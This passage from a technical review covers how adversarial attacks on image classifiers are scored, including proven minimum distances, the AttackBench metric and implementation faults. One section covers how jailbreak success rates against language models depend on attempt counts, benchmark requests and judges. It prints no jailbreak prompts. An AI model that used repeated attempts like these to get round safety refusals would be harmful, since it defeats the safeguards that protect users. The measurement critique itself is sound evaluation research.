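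Scionis and colleagues measured the reordering in a larger set of published defenses by recomputing the ranking at ten limits under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks. In $L_2$ on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defenses moved by at least five places. In $L_\infty$ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. RobustBench, the best-known ranking of defenses, uses AutoAttack accuracy at one fixed limit.

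However, changes in rank can make small differences look large. At the usual $L_2$ limit of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 defenses have accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%. With 1,000 test images, the best and worst of the five are only 16 images apart, so a slight shift in the curves can move a defense by several places. Some reordering is also inevitable at very small limits, where the ranking approaches a ranking by accuracy on unperturbed images.

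Robustness curves can also cross when the gap at the standard limit is large. At that limit, 0.5, a defense trained against $L_\infty$ attacks keeps 71.1% accuracy, and one trained against three norms at once keeps 58.9%. The second defense is ahead at larger limits, and the area under its curve is about 1.5% larger. Scionis and colleagues computed these areas with their own ensemble of attacks. In $L_\infty$, they found only one pair of defenses whose ranking changed above the standard limit, so most of the reordering there probably happens below it.

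The usual limits are conventions. Researchers generally test MNIST networks at 0.1 or 0.3 in $L_\infty$ and CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, and Risse and colleagues know of no stated reasons for these values. Brendel and colleagues instead used, for each model, the $L_\infty$ limit at which the best attack left about 50% accuracy. This is sensible for comparing attacks, since all attacks have similar success rates at a limit where nearly every input is safe or nearly every input is vulnerable. But the limit differs from model to model, so the success rates can't be used to compare models.

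A single limit is the right choice when the threat model fixes it. Suppose a system compares each incoming image with a stored original and rejects it if any pixel differs by more than 4/255. An adversarial example at 5/255 is useless to an attacker, so the system's owner needs the success rate at 4/255. Without such a rule, 4/255 is only one of many possible limits, and readers need the curve to see whether the attacks rank the same at the others.

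### Success rates for language models

Attacks on language models, called jailbreaks, try to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. There is usually no agreed way to measure how much a jailbreak changes a request, and nobody can compute a proven optimum. Researchers therefore rely on the success rate, normally the fraction of harmful requests for which the attack gets at least one successful response. Without a perturbation limit, this rate depends on the number of attempts, the requests, and the judge (the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success).

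Extra attempts alone can turn a low success rate into a high one. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-0.99^K$, which is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses 392 because of a published comparison in which one method scored 89% by choosing the best of 392 responses to each request, while another scored 31% with only one response.

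Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2, an older model, 50 times without any jailbreak, and the success rate was 83%. An earlier study gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts each on the same model, and the best scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of a jailbreak's score can come from repetition.

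The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreaks on 50 requests. Under the original settings, the first had a success rate of 64% and the second 32%. After a change in how many responses each could collect, the rates were 16% and 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the first jailbreak could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts. This plot resembles a robustness curve with attempts in place of distance, and it helps show whether attacks on a model succeed rarely or never.

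Most jailbreaks also have settings, and papers tend to report results for the best one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested one jailbreak under each of nine settings on 100 requests. The average setting succeeded on 39.7% of the requests and the best on 69%. Three settings together succeeded on 88% because they worked on different requests, though part of that gain may again come from more attempts.

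The requests in a benchmark may not be harmful. One benchmark had ten requests about political activities that were supposed to violate AI companies' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The benchmark had reported success rates above 80% in this category, but an answer to a permitted request should not count as a successful attack.

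The choice of judge causes the largest discrepancies. Nguyen and colleagues gave the responses to eight jailbreaks to several judges. One judge counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and it ranked one family of jailbreaks first, with a success rate of 96.0%. Another judge, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each response was, ranked the same family last, with 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses to this family and found that 31 merely restated the request.

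A judge that is equally accurate on every model can still make equally vulnerable models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two models succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first model, the judge recognizes 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. On the second, it recognizes 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge's errors separately for each model and each jailbreak.

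## Seven attacks measured against proven optima

We can score the same attacks on the same inputs by average distance, optimal share and success rate if the networks are small enough for a solver. Marro and Lombardi did this with seven attacks on 18 networks, using about 2,250 images for each network. The only similar test they knew of, by Carlini and colleagues, covered one attack and ten images.

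### The networks, the attacks and the solver

Nine of the networks classify MNIST digits and nine classify CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset, Marro and Lombardi trained three architectures (A, B and C) in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training and what they call ReLU training. ReLU training is adversarial training with extra steps that reduce the number of ReLUs a solver has to branch on.

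The networks have between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters, and five of the six designs have a single hidden layer. Their accuracy is 84% to 96% on MNIST and only 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10. Each distance is to the nearest input that changes the model's own prediction, so misclassified images don't get a distance of zero.

The seven attacks are the fast gradient method, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, Brendel-Bethge and one that only adds random noise. All are untargeted and use the $L_\infty$ norm. For attacks that need a perturbation limit, Marro and Lombardi tried smaller and smaller limits and finished with a binary search. They also changed five attacks to return the closest adversarial example found instead of the last one.

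They ran everything with two groups of settings. The "strong" settings took three months to tune and allow most attacks thousands of steps per run. The "balanced" settings mostly allow 100 or 200 steps, and with them the whole pool ran in about eight hours on a desktop computer. The figures below are for the strong settings unless stated otherwise.

The exact solver was MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues. It started from the closest adversarial example the attacks had found and ran for up to two hours on each hard input. The solver and the strong attacks together took about 45,000 core-hours, or five years on a single core. In the published plots, no attack pool found a distance below the proven minimum, which is some evidence that the proofs are sound.

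### How many minima the solver proved

Marro and Lombardi left out inputs for which the solver did not prove a minimum to within 0.00001. They report that this removed an average of 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases. It removed more than 40% of the cases on two of the CIFAR-10 networks and none on three others.

These counts may be wrong. Marro (2022), in *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, describes the same experiment and gives identical distance results, but reports excluding only 4.4% and 1.6%. Only Marro's count is consistent with the published result that, on the ordinary version of MNIST network A, the attacks together came within 1/255 of the minimum on 98.16% of inputs. Marro's count leaves 2,229 inputs, and 2,188 of those is 98.16%. The later count leaves 2,138, and no whole number out of 2,138 rounds to 98.16%.

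By the same calculation, the percentages for all nine MNIST networks are possible with Marro's counts but impossible with the later paper's. So the distance results probably cover more inputs than the later paper states. Either its counts of proven minima are wrong, or its results include some inputs whose minimum the solver had not proved.

### Three leaders on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10

Marro and Lombardi report four numbers for each attack. The first is the share of inputs on which the attack found an adversarial example at any distance. The second is the excess distance, which they describe as how far the attack's mean distance lies above the mean minimum, so it is a ratio of means. They compute it for each network and then average over the nine networks, so each network counts equally.

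The third number is the optimal share with an absolute tolerance of 1/255. The fourth, $R^2$, measures how well a straight line predicts the true distances from the attack's distances. If the best-fitting line predicts $\hat d_i=\alpha_0+\alpha_1 d_i$ for input $i$, and $\bar d^*$ is the mean of the true minima, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (d_i^*-\hat d_i)^2}{\sum_i (d_i^*-\bar d^*)^2}$$

A value of 1 means the line predicts every minimum exactly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average each time. Of the three invented attacks, A has an $R^2$ of 1 because its distances are always 1.1 times the minimum. B's $R^2$ is only 0.0001 because of its two distances of 30. C also has an $R^2$ of 1, but the calculation uses only the six inputs where it succeeds and leaves out its four failures.

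These are the results on MNIST:

| Attack | Found an example | Excess distance | Within 1/255 | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 10.9% | 53.6% | 0.966 |
| PGD | 100% | 11.0% | 51.8% | 0.975 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 0.910 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 99.99% | 18.5% | 58.8% | 0.812 |
| DeepFool | 100% | 21.6% | 44.2% | 0.923 |
| Fast gradient | 99.7% | 44.4% | 28.2% | 0.761 |
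| Random noise | 99.5% | 414% | 0.8% | 0.623 |

The first column is nearly useless for comparing the attacks, since even random noise eventually fools the network on 99.5% of inputs. A different attack does best in each of the other three columns. BIM has the lowest excess distance, but beats PGD by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Brendel-Bethge comes within 1/255 most often, and PGD has the highest $R^2$.

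Brendel-Bethge resembles the invented attack B. It gets very close to the minimum more often than any other attack, but its misses are large. If its near-optimal results added nothing to the excess, its results on the remaining 41% of inputs would exceed the minimum by an average of about 45% of the mean minimum. The same estimate for BIM is about 23%. Large, irregular misses also explain why Brendel-Bethge has a lower $R^2$ than every attack except the fast gradient method and random noise.

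On CIFAR-10, DeepFool leads on all three measures:

| Attack | Found an example | Excess distance | Within 1/255 | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100% | 6.1% | 95.1% | 0.989 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.98% | 10.7% | 90.1% | 0.926 |
| PGD | 100% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.952 |
| BIM | 92.0% | 20.0% | 80.3% | 0.934 |
| Fast gradient | 100% | 31.8% | 69.2% | 0.847 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 100% | 509% | 42.7% | 0.174 |
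| Random noise | 99.99% | 1,207% | 2.5% | 0.910 |

DeepFool ranked only fifth in excess distance on MNIST. One likely reason it did better on CIFAR-10 is that the minimum distances there are mostly much smaller. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, and that approximation is more accurate over short distances.

Two of the poor results on CIFAR-10 probably come from the attacks' settings rather than the ideas behind them. BIM took 5,000 steps, each of which could change a pixel by at most 0.00001, so no pixel could move by more than 0.05. Some minima on the ReLU-trained networks are well above 0.1, so BIM could not reach them. With the balanced settings, BIM could move a pixel by up to 0.2 in 200 steps of 0.001, and it found an adversarial example for every input.

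Brendel-Bethge's excess distance was 51% with the balanced settings and 509% with the strong ones. The attack starts at a distant image and moves toward the original. The strong settings gave it 25 times as many steps but made each step 100 times smaller, so it may have run out of steps before it got close. Marro and Lombardi conjecture that more computing does not necessarily make attacks more predictable, but their two groups of settings are a weak test of this because the step sizes changed along with the number of steps.

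### Can we correct a predictable overestimate?

Marro and Lombardi care about $R^2$ because of a defense they propose, called Counter-Attack. It runs an attack on every incoming input and flags the input if the attack finds an adversarial example within a set distance. The defender needs only the distance, not the adversarial example itself. An attack whose distances are always 10% too large would work as well as an exact one, because dividing by 1.1 gives the true distance.

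The argument is correct for errors that are that regular. Random noise on CIFAR-10 is an extreme case. Its distances are about 13 times the minimum, yet its $R^2$ of 0.91 is close to that of the Carlini-Wagner attack. In a linear model with two labels, doubling the gap between the two logits doubles both the minimum distance and the amount of noise needed to change the label. The noise distance is then roughly a fixed multiple of the minimum, and these small networks may be close enough to linear for much of that pattern to hold.

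But an $R^2$ of 0.91 still leaves large errors. After the best straight-line correction, the typical error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the true distances, or 30% of that standard deviation for random noise and about 10% for DeepFool. When Marro and Lombardi kept the smallest distance that any of the seven attacks found for each input, $R^2$ rose to 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, which leaves typical errors of about 9% and 5% of the standard deviation.

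$R^2$ also depends on how much the true distances vary between inputs. The same error of 0.002 gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 if the true distances have a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.99 if the standard deviation is 0.02. A higher $R^2$ on one network than on another is therefore weak evidence that the attack works better there.

The least-squares line behind $R^2$ is sensitive to outliers, so a few very large overestimates can distort the correction for everything else. Marro and Lombardi therefore also tried quantile regression, which fits a line that a chosen share of the true distances should fall below. They fitted lines for 1%, 50% and 99% on four fifths of the inputs and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every input had been tested once. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the nine networks for each dataset.

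| Intended share below the line | Actual share, MNIST | Actual share, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% to 1.2% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| 50% | 49.8% to 50.3% | 49.9% to 50.1% |
| 99% | 89.8% to 99.0% | 96.2% to 98.9% |

The 50% and 1% lines worked almost perfectly. The 99% line did much worse on some MNIST networks, with up to about 10% of the true distances above it instead of 1%. This is probably because the attacks often find the exact minimum, so for many inputs the true distance equals the attack's distance. The 99% line runs along the edge of that cluster, and a tiny shift in the line puts many inputs on the wrong side.

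This failure matters little in practice, because the attack's own distance is always a valid upper bound. A defender needs the 1% line more, because a heuristic attack alone can't provide any lower bound. The true minimum distance should exceed this line 99% of the time. With the balanced settings, the 1% line failed noticeably on one network, where an average of 4.1% of the true distances fell below it.

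Marro and Lombardi also used the lines to classify inputs as robust or not robust at a given limit. For most limits, the 50% line gave the best balance between missing robust inputs and wrongly classifying others as robust.

A bigger difficulty is that fitting any of these lines requires proven minima. The tests held back images but never a whole network, so they don't show that a correction carries over to a network too large for the solver. The pool's excess distances suggest that it often won't. Even among the MNIST networks, they range from 1.5% on the ordinary version of network A to 8.8% on the adversarially trained version of network C. Scaling C's distances down by A's correction would leave them about 7% too large.

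Marro points out that an attacker who knows the correction could search for inputs on which the defender's attack overestimates the distance by more than usual. The 1% error rate holds for ordinary test images, not for inputs chosen this way.

### How 1/255 flatters attacks at small distances

A fixed tolerance is more lenient when distances are small. Relative to the minimum, PGD does much worse on CIFAR-10, where its excess distance is 19.4%, than on MNIST, where it is 11.0%. Yet it comes within 1/255 of the minimum on 77% of the CIFAR-10 inputs and only 52% of the MNIST inputs. Even the single-step fast gradient method comes that close on 69% of the CIFAR-10 inputs, with an average excess of 32%.

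Adversarial training has a similar effect on the scores because it increases the distances. For the pool of all seven attacks, Marro gives these averages over the three designs:

| Dataset and training | Excess distance | Within 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 3.1% | 97.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 5.2% | 68.4% |
| MNIST, ReLU | 3.9% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 3.6% | 96.9% |
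| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 1.3% | 98.3% |

On MNIST, the share within 1/255 falls by 29 percentage points with adversarial training. Part of this is a real loss of accuracy, since the excess distance also rises. To see how much the tolerance matters by itself, we can compare networks on which the pool had nearly the same excess distance:

| Network | Largest minima, roughly | Excess distance | Within 1/255 |
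|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 A, adversarial | 0.04 | 4.4% | 95.9% |
| MNIST C, ordinary | 0.08 | 4.5% | 96.9% |
| MNIST C, ReLU | 0.25 | 4.8% | 68.2% |
| MNIST B, adversarial | 0.3 | 4.3% | 75.1% |

Relative to the minimum distance, the attacks do about equally well on all four networks, but the share of results within 1/255 of the minimum is 20 to 30 points lower on the two networks with large minima. Most of the drop on MNIST is therefore probably due to the 1/255 tolerance. Marro suggests that adversarial and ReLU training may make it harder for attacks to measure robustness. The excess distances support this for adversarial training on both datasets, but the evidence for ReLU training is mixed because the CIFAR-10 networks trained that way have the lowest excess.

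### What an attack adds to a pool

The pool of seven has an average excess distance of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.9% and 6.1% for the best single attacks. It comes within 1/255 on 80% and 98% of inputs. Most of the gain comes from the first few attacks. For each pool size, Marro and Lombardi picked the combination with the highest $R^2$:

| Pool size | MNIST pool | Excess | CIFAR-10 pool | Excess |
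|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PGD | 11.0% | DeepFool | 6.1% |
| 2 | and Carlini-Wagner | 8.0% | and PGD | 4.7% |
| 3 | and Brendel-Bethge | 4.7% | and Carlini-Wagner | 2.5% |
| 4 | and DeepFool | 4.4% | and Brendel-Bethge | 2.2% |
| 5 | and BIM | 4.1% | and BIM | 2.2% |

Adding the fast gradient method and random noise changes none of these figures. Using $R^2$ as the criterion does affect which attacks enter first. With the balanced settings, the best MNIST pair was BIM and Brendel-Bethge, with an excess of 6.1%. The pair chosen under the strong settings had a higher excess, 8.0%, even though BIM and Brendel-Bethge are both slightly better under those settings. Choosing by excess distance would almost certainly have given a different pair under the strong settings.

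An attack's own average is a weak indicator of its value to a pool. The table shows how the full pool's excess distance changes when one attack is removed.

| Missing attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| BIM | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| DeepFool | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| PGD | 4.3% | 2.5% |

On MNIST, removing Brendel-Bethge worsens the pool's results more than removing any other attack, although three other attacks have a lower excess distance on their own. The pool keeps only the smallest distance for each input, so an attack's bad results don't matter when another attack does better on the same input. An attack's contribution therefore depends on how often, and by how much, it beats all the others. Brendel-Bethge starts far from the original image and follows the decision boundary toward it, so it can find adversarial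 examples that attacks starting at the original image miss. Even on CIFAR-10, where its own average excess is 509%, the pool is slightly worse without it.

BIM and PGD are the two best single attacks on MNIST by excess distance, but they work so similarly that either can largely replace the other.

The invented attacks behave the same way. Together, A, B and C have a mean distance of 5.58, close to the true mean of 5.5. Removing B, which has by far the worst mean on its own (10.7), raises the pool's mean to 6.04, while removing A, which has a mean of 6.05, raises it only to 5.60. Removing C changes nothing, because A or B does at least as well on every input.

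Which attack is most valuable also depends on the measure. On MNIST, removing Brendel-Bethge lowers the pool's $R^2$ from 0.992 to 0.990, while removing Carlini-Wagner lowers it to 0.989. These differences are small, but they reverse the order of the two attacks.

Running a pool of five or six attacks takes a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi also tested faster settings that allow 100, 1,000 or 10,000 runs of the model per input. They found that DeepFool gave adequate distances after very few runs, which makes it a sensible choice when there is time for only one attack. They left Carlini-Wagner and Brendel-Bethge out of this test because the number of runs those attacks need depends on how many inputs they process at once.

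### Small networks and one norm

The low excess distances hold for networks that Marro and Lombardi chose after spending about four months looking for designs that were accurate enough and that the solver could still handle. A network that is easy for a solver may also be easy for an attack, because fewer ReLUs change state near each input. On the larger defended network that Croce and colleagues tested, the Carlini-Wagner attack missed adversarial examples for most images, so it is not safe to assume an excess of 10% to 20% there.

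All the distances are in $L_\infty$, and the ranking could change in another norm. The Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, was originally strongest in $L_2$, and Marro and Lombardi wrote their own version of it for this experiment. Inputs without a proven minimum could also raise the averages. By Marro's counts, the solver left the most inputs unproven on the adversarially trained version of MNIST network C, where the pool also had its highest excess distance.

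*UG100 Dataset* (Marro and Lombardi, 2022) contains the adversarial examples and distances for all seven attacks, along with the solver's bounds and running times, so anyone can recompute the scores. Researchers can replace the 1/255 tolerance with a relative one, or use the bounds to bracket the share of optimal results when some minima are unproven. They can also run a new attack on the same networks and compare its distances with the proven minima.

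Marro and Lombardi intended the dataset as a benchmark for new attacks, but no published comparison appears to have used it that way. The networks may be too small to interest attack developers. Cinà and colleagues ran their much larger comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, most of which are far too large for a solver to prove minimum distances.

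## Scores relative to the best attack in a pool

Solvers can't prove minimum distances for most networks, so AttackBench replaces the minimum with the smallest distance that any attack in a pool found for the same image. Because this distance belongs to a real adversarial example, it is an upper bound on the minimum, usually a tighter one than a single attack gives. On Marro and Lombardi's small networks, the distance from a pool of seven attacks exceeded the minimum by only 2% to 4% on average, but the excess on large networks is unknown.

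### How the score works

Cinà and colleagues call their score optimality. For one network, the calculation has five steps:

1. Run every attack on the same images and record its smallest distance for each image.
2. For each image, take the smallest of these distances as the pool distance.
3. Find the largest pool distance, $L$. At this limit, the pool has fooled the network on every image.
4. Compute the area under the attack's robustness curve from 0 to $L$, and the same area for the pool.
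5. Subtract each area from $\rho(0)L$, where $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and divide the attack's result by the pool's:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\rho(0)\,L-\int_0^L\rho_{\text{attack}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,L-\int_0^L\rho_{\text{pool}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

The product $\rho(0)L$ is the area for an attack that finds no adversarial examples within $L$. The numerator is therefore the area that the attack removes, and the denominator is the area that the pool removes. An attack scores 1 if it matches the pool on every image and 0 if it finds nothing within $L$. The formula printed by Cinà and colleagues has the accuracy at $L$ in place of $\rho(0)$. Accuracy against the pool is zero at $L$, so this formula would give worse attacks higher scores. Scionis and colleagues use the same score and print the formula with $\rho(0)$.

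The area under a robustness curve up to $L$ is the average distance, with every distance above $L$ cut off at $L$. Images that the network already gets wrong have distance 0 and drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. We can therefore write the score as a sum over the correctly classified images:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i\left(L-\min(d_i,L)\right)}{\sum_i\left(L-d_i^{\text{pool}}\right)}$$

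For the three invented attacks, the largest pool distance on the original ten inputs is 10. The table gives their scores on those ten inputs, then their scores when an eleventh input is added. The eleventh input has a minimum distance of 100, which all three attacks find exactly.

| | Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten inputs: mean, cut off at 10 | 5.58 | 5.95 | 6.70 | 6.40 |
| 10 minus that mean | 4.42 | 4.05 | 3.30 | 3.60 |
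| Score | 1 | 0.916 | 0.747 | 0.814 |
| Eleven inputs: mean, cut off at 100 | 14.16 | 14.59 | 18.82 | 47.64 |
| 100 minus that mean | 85.84 | 85.41 | 81.18 | 52.36 |
| Score | 1 | 0.995 | 0.946 | 0.610 |

With ten inputs, C outranks B even though C fails on four inputs and B on none. An attack can exceed the pool distance on an input by at most $L$ minus that distance, so failures on hard inputs add little to its total. C's failures on inputs 7 to 10 add 3, 2, 1 and 0 units, or 6 in all, compared with the pool's total of 44.2. Its small excess distances on the other inputs add another 2.2. B's two distances of 30 are cut off at 10, but they are on easy inputs and add 11.2 units.

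The eleventh input reverses the order of B and C even though it adds nothing to either total, since $100-100=0$. It only raises $L$ from 10 to 100, so that each of C's failures counts as a distance of 100. Any distance above 11.5 for the eleventh input would have put B ahead of C.

In a real test, $L$ is the pool distance of a single image, the hardest of several thousand. $L$ works like the penalty for failures in a mean distance, except that it depends on which images are in the test set. Adding images can raise $L$ but never lower it.

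A large $L$ also pushes the scores of attacks that rarely fail toward 1. If $m$ is the mean pool distance, an attack's mean, after the cut-off, lies above the pool's by

$$(1-\text{score})\left(\frac{L}{m}-1\right)$$

A score of 0.98 means an excess of 2% if $L$ is twice the mean pool distance, but 18% if $L$ is ten times the mean. A one-point difference between two attacks can therefore be trivial on one network and substantial on another.

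### The AttackBench results

Cinà and colleagues took their 102 attack implementations from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. They tested them on five CIFAR-10 networks with all 10,000 test images, and tested the more promising ones on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images. They report 815 experiments in total, but the counts they list, 510 for CIFAR-10 and 140 for ImageNet, add up to 650.

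Every attack had a query budget of 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps with one forward and one backward pass each. To enforce the budget without editing the attacks' code, Cinà and colleagues put a wrapper around the network that counts the passes and stores the closest adversarial example found so far. When the passes run out, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no further progress.

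Fixed-limit attacks had to share the 2,000 passes among ten limits, which left about 100 steps per limit. The search for the smallest limit at which an attack succeeds begins at a set value, such as 10 in $L_1$ or 1/255 in $L_\infty$. It doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success until it has an interval containing the answer, then continues by binary search.

The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over the five networks. Scores are percentages, and the success rate is measured with no limit on perturbation size.

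| Attack and code | Norm | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero, original | $L_0$ | 100% | 98.4 |
| PDPGD, AdvLib | $L_0$ | 99.5% | 39.3 |
| PDPGD, AdvLib | $L_1$ | 99.8% | 93.2 |
| APGD, original | $L_1$ | 100% | 90.9 |
| APGD, ART | $L_1$ | 98.8% | 25.6 |
| DDN, Foolbox | $L_2$ | 100% | 92.9 |
| BIM, ART | $L_2$ | 95.7% | 22.6 |
| APGD, original | $L_\infty$ | 100% | 97.5 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | $L_\infty$ | 98.3% | 46.8 |

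AdvLib, ART and Foolbox are software libraries. σ-zero is an attack designed for $L_0$, and PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the image and the weight of its misclassification penalty together.

PDPGD almost always fools the network in $L_0$, but it changes far more pixels than necessary. On one of the five networks, it succeeded on every image but scored only 14.5. The same attack came first in $L_1$. DeepFool also did badly in this comparison, although it was the best single attack on Marro and Lombardi's small CIFAR-10 networks. It stops once the label changes, so it used only about 260 of its 2,000 passes. Its linear approximation is also probably worse on larger networks.

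The scores of attacks that often fail need more caution. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network in $L_2$, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it can't have searched for adversarial perturbations. Its success rate was 5.2%. Shirian and colleagues used a standard network of the same design from the same source, and it misclassified 5.2% of the test images before any attack. The "successes" were therefore almost certainly images that the network already got wrong. The formula gives such an attack a score of 0, but Cinà and colleagues list 66.2 without explaining why. The entries for attacks that succeed on nearly every image don't have this contradiction.

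### One ranking from several networks

The overall score is a plain average over networks, so the choice of networks can decide the ranking. These are the $L_2$ scores of three attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks, from the appendix to the paper by Cinà and colleagues. The averages in the last row are calculated from the rows above.

| Network | DDN | APGD | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
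| Certified defense | 88.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 97.9 | 96.6 | 62.5 |
| Defense that obscures gradients | 83.2 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.4 |
| Average | 92.9 | 92.9 | 76.0 |

DDN and APGD are tied. Without the certified defense, APGD would lead by 95.8 to 93.9. Without the defense that obscures gradients, DDN would lead by 95.3 to 92.9. ALMA is first or joint first on two of the five networks, but its average is not in the top five. Someone testing a model trained like the one in the last row would do better with ALMA than with DDN or APGD.

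### Budgets, restarts and faulty code

The largest gap between two versions of one attack is in $L_1$, where the original APGD scored 90.9 and ART's version scored 25.6. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to ART's extra random starts, which used up the passes before the search could reach small limits. Restarts may not explain the whole gap. In $L_2$ on the undefended network, ART's version scored 95.8, close to the original's 97.9. Extra starts probably do little harm when the first one succeeds.

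With enough passes, restarts can instead help an attack. Shirian and colleagues (2026) tested this on 700 ImageNet images with an $L_1$ limit of 20. A single APGD run of 100 steps succeeded on 88.7% of the images, compared with 90.3% for a single FMN run of 500 steps. They then ran APGD again with new random seeds and kept the result with the highest loss for each image. APGD's success rate rose to 91.1% with two runs and 92.4% with five. A second run is therefore enough to rank APGD above FMN, even though two APGD runs still take fewer steps than the FMN run. Counting an image as a success if any run succeeded on it could have raised APGD's figures but not lowered them.

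The ranking also reversed when Shirian and colleagues gave both attacks five times as much computing on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images. APGD rose from 95.6% to 98.1% and overtook FMN, which rose from 96.0% to 96.4%. A comparison at 2,000 passes, like AttackBench's, is therefore a poor guide to the ranking at 200 or 20,000.

Counting passes instead of steps makes the comparison fairer, because a step can take more passes in one implementation than in another. The Carlini-Wagner attack needs the gradient of the difference between two logits, which can be computed in one backward pass. ART's version uses two because it computes the gradient of each logit separately. On the undefended network in $L_2$, ART's version used an average of 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes and scored 84.8. Foolbox's version used 780 of each and scored 95.8.

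The number of passes is still an imperfect measure of running time. In $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code took more than twice as long as AdvLib's PGD, although it made fewer passes. In $L_1$ on ImageNet, APGD scored 98.0 and PDPGD scored 97.3, but APGD took three times as long.

Cinà and colleagues ran nearly every implementation with its default settings, so the scores reflect those settings as much as the attacks themselves. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2 in $L_2$ and AdvLib's version scored 95.9. The original maximizes cross-entropy by default. AdvLib uses the difference between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one, divided by a measure of the logits' spread, so that very confident predictions do not make the gradient vanish. The different losses may explain the gap, but the two versions scored almost the same on most of the CIFAR-10 networks, where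 their default losses also differed.

The Carlini-Wagner attack was an exception to the rule about defaults, because its usual search for the constant $c$ would far exceed the budget. Cinà and colleagues limited the whole search to 2,000 passes, so the resulting score is weak evidence of how the attack performs with the longer search it was designed for.

A low score can also come from a part of the code that has little to do with the attack's main idea. The Brendel-Bethge attack, for example, averaged only 30.9 in $L_2$. On the undefended network, it made 634 forward passes per image and no backward passes, and its success rate was 5.4%, barely above the network's ordinary error rate. It must have spent its time looking for a misclassified image to start from and never begun to follow the border between labels. On the network where it usually found a starting point, it scored 78.5. On Marro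 and Lombardi's MNIST networks, where it had no trouble finding one, it came close to the minimum more often than any other single attack.

Even the batch size can affect an attack's results. The TorchAttacks version of APGD stopped after one pass when given images in batches of 128, but did about as well as the original code in $L_\infty$ when given them one at a time. Cinà and colleagues also found code that crashed, such as TorchAttacks' DeepFool, which stopped with an error if any image in the batch had a label equal to the number of classes.

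A simpler fault is returning the last image instead of the closest adversarial one. Suppose an attack finds adversarial examples at distances 2.4, 2.1 and 2.6, and its final step moves back to an image that the network classifies correctly. The code returns that last image, which counts as a failure, even though the search found an adversarial example at 2.1. AttackBench's wrapper corrects this by storing the closest example. This makes the comparison between search methods fairer, but someone who runs the same library without the wrapper may get worse results than the ranking suggests.

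### Small ensembles with a fixed budget

No attack in AttackBench scored 100, so combining attacks must give smaller distances on at least some images. But running a whole pool takes a lot of computation. For $L_0$, Scionis and colleagues (2026) use three attacks, each with one ordinary run, five random restarts and nine targeted runs. At up to 1,000 passes per run, this can take 45,000 passes per image. They therefore looked for ensembles, small selections from the pool, that find distances almost as small with far fewer passes.

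Scionis and colleagues start with no attacks. At each step, they add passes to one run, in multiples of 100, choosing the run and number of passes that raise the average score most per added pass. They saved the ensembles at budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They built them on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network and norm. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the ensembles were not tailored to the networks used to build them.

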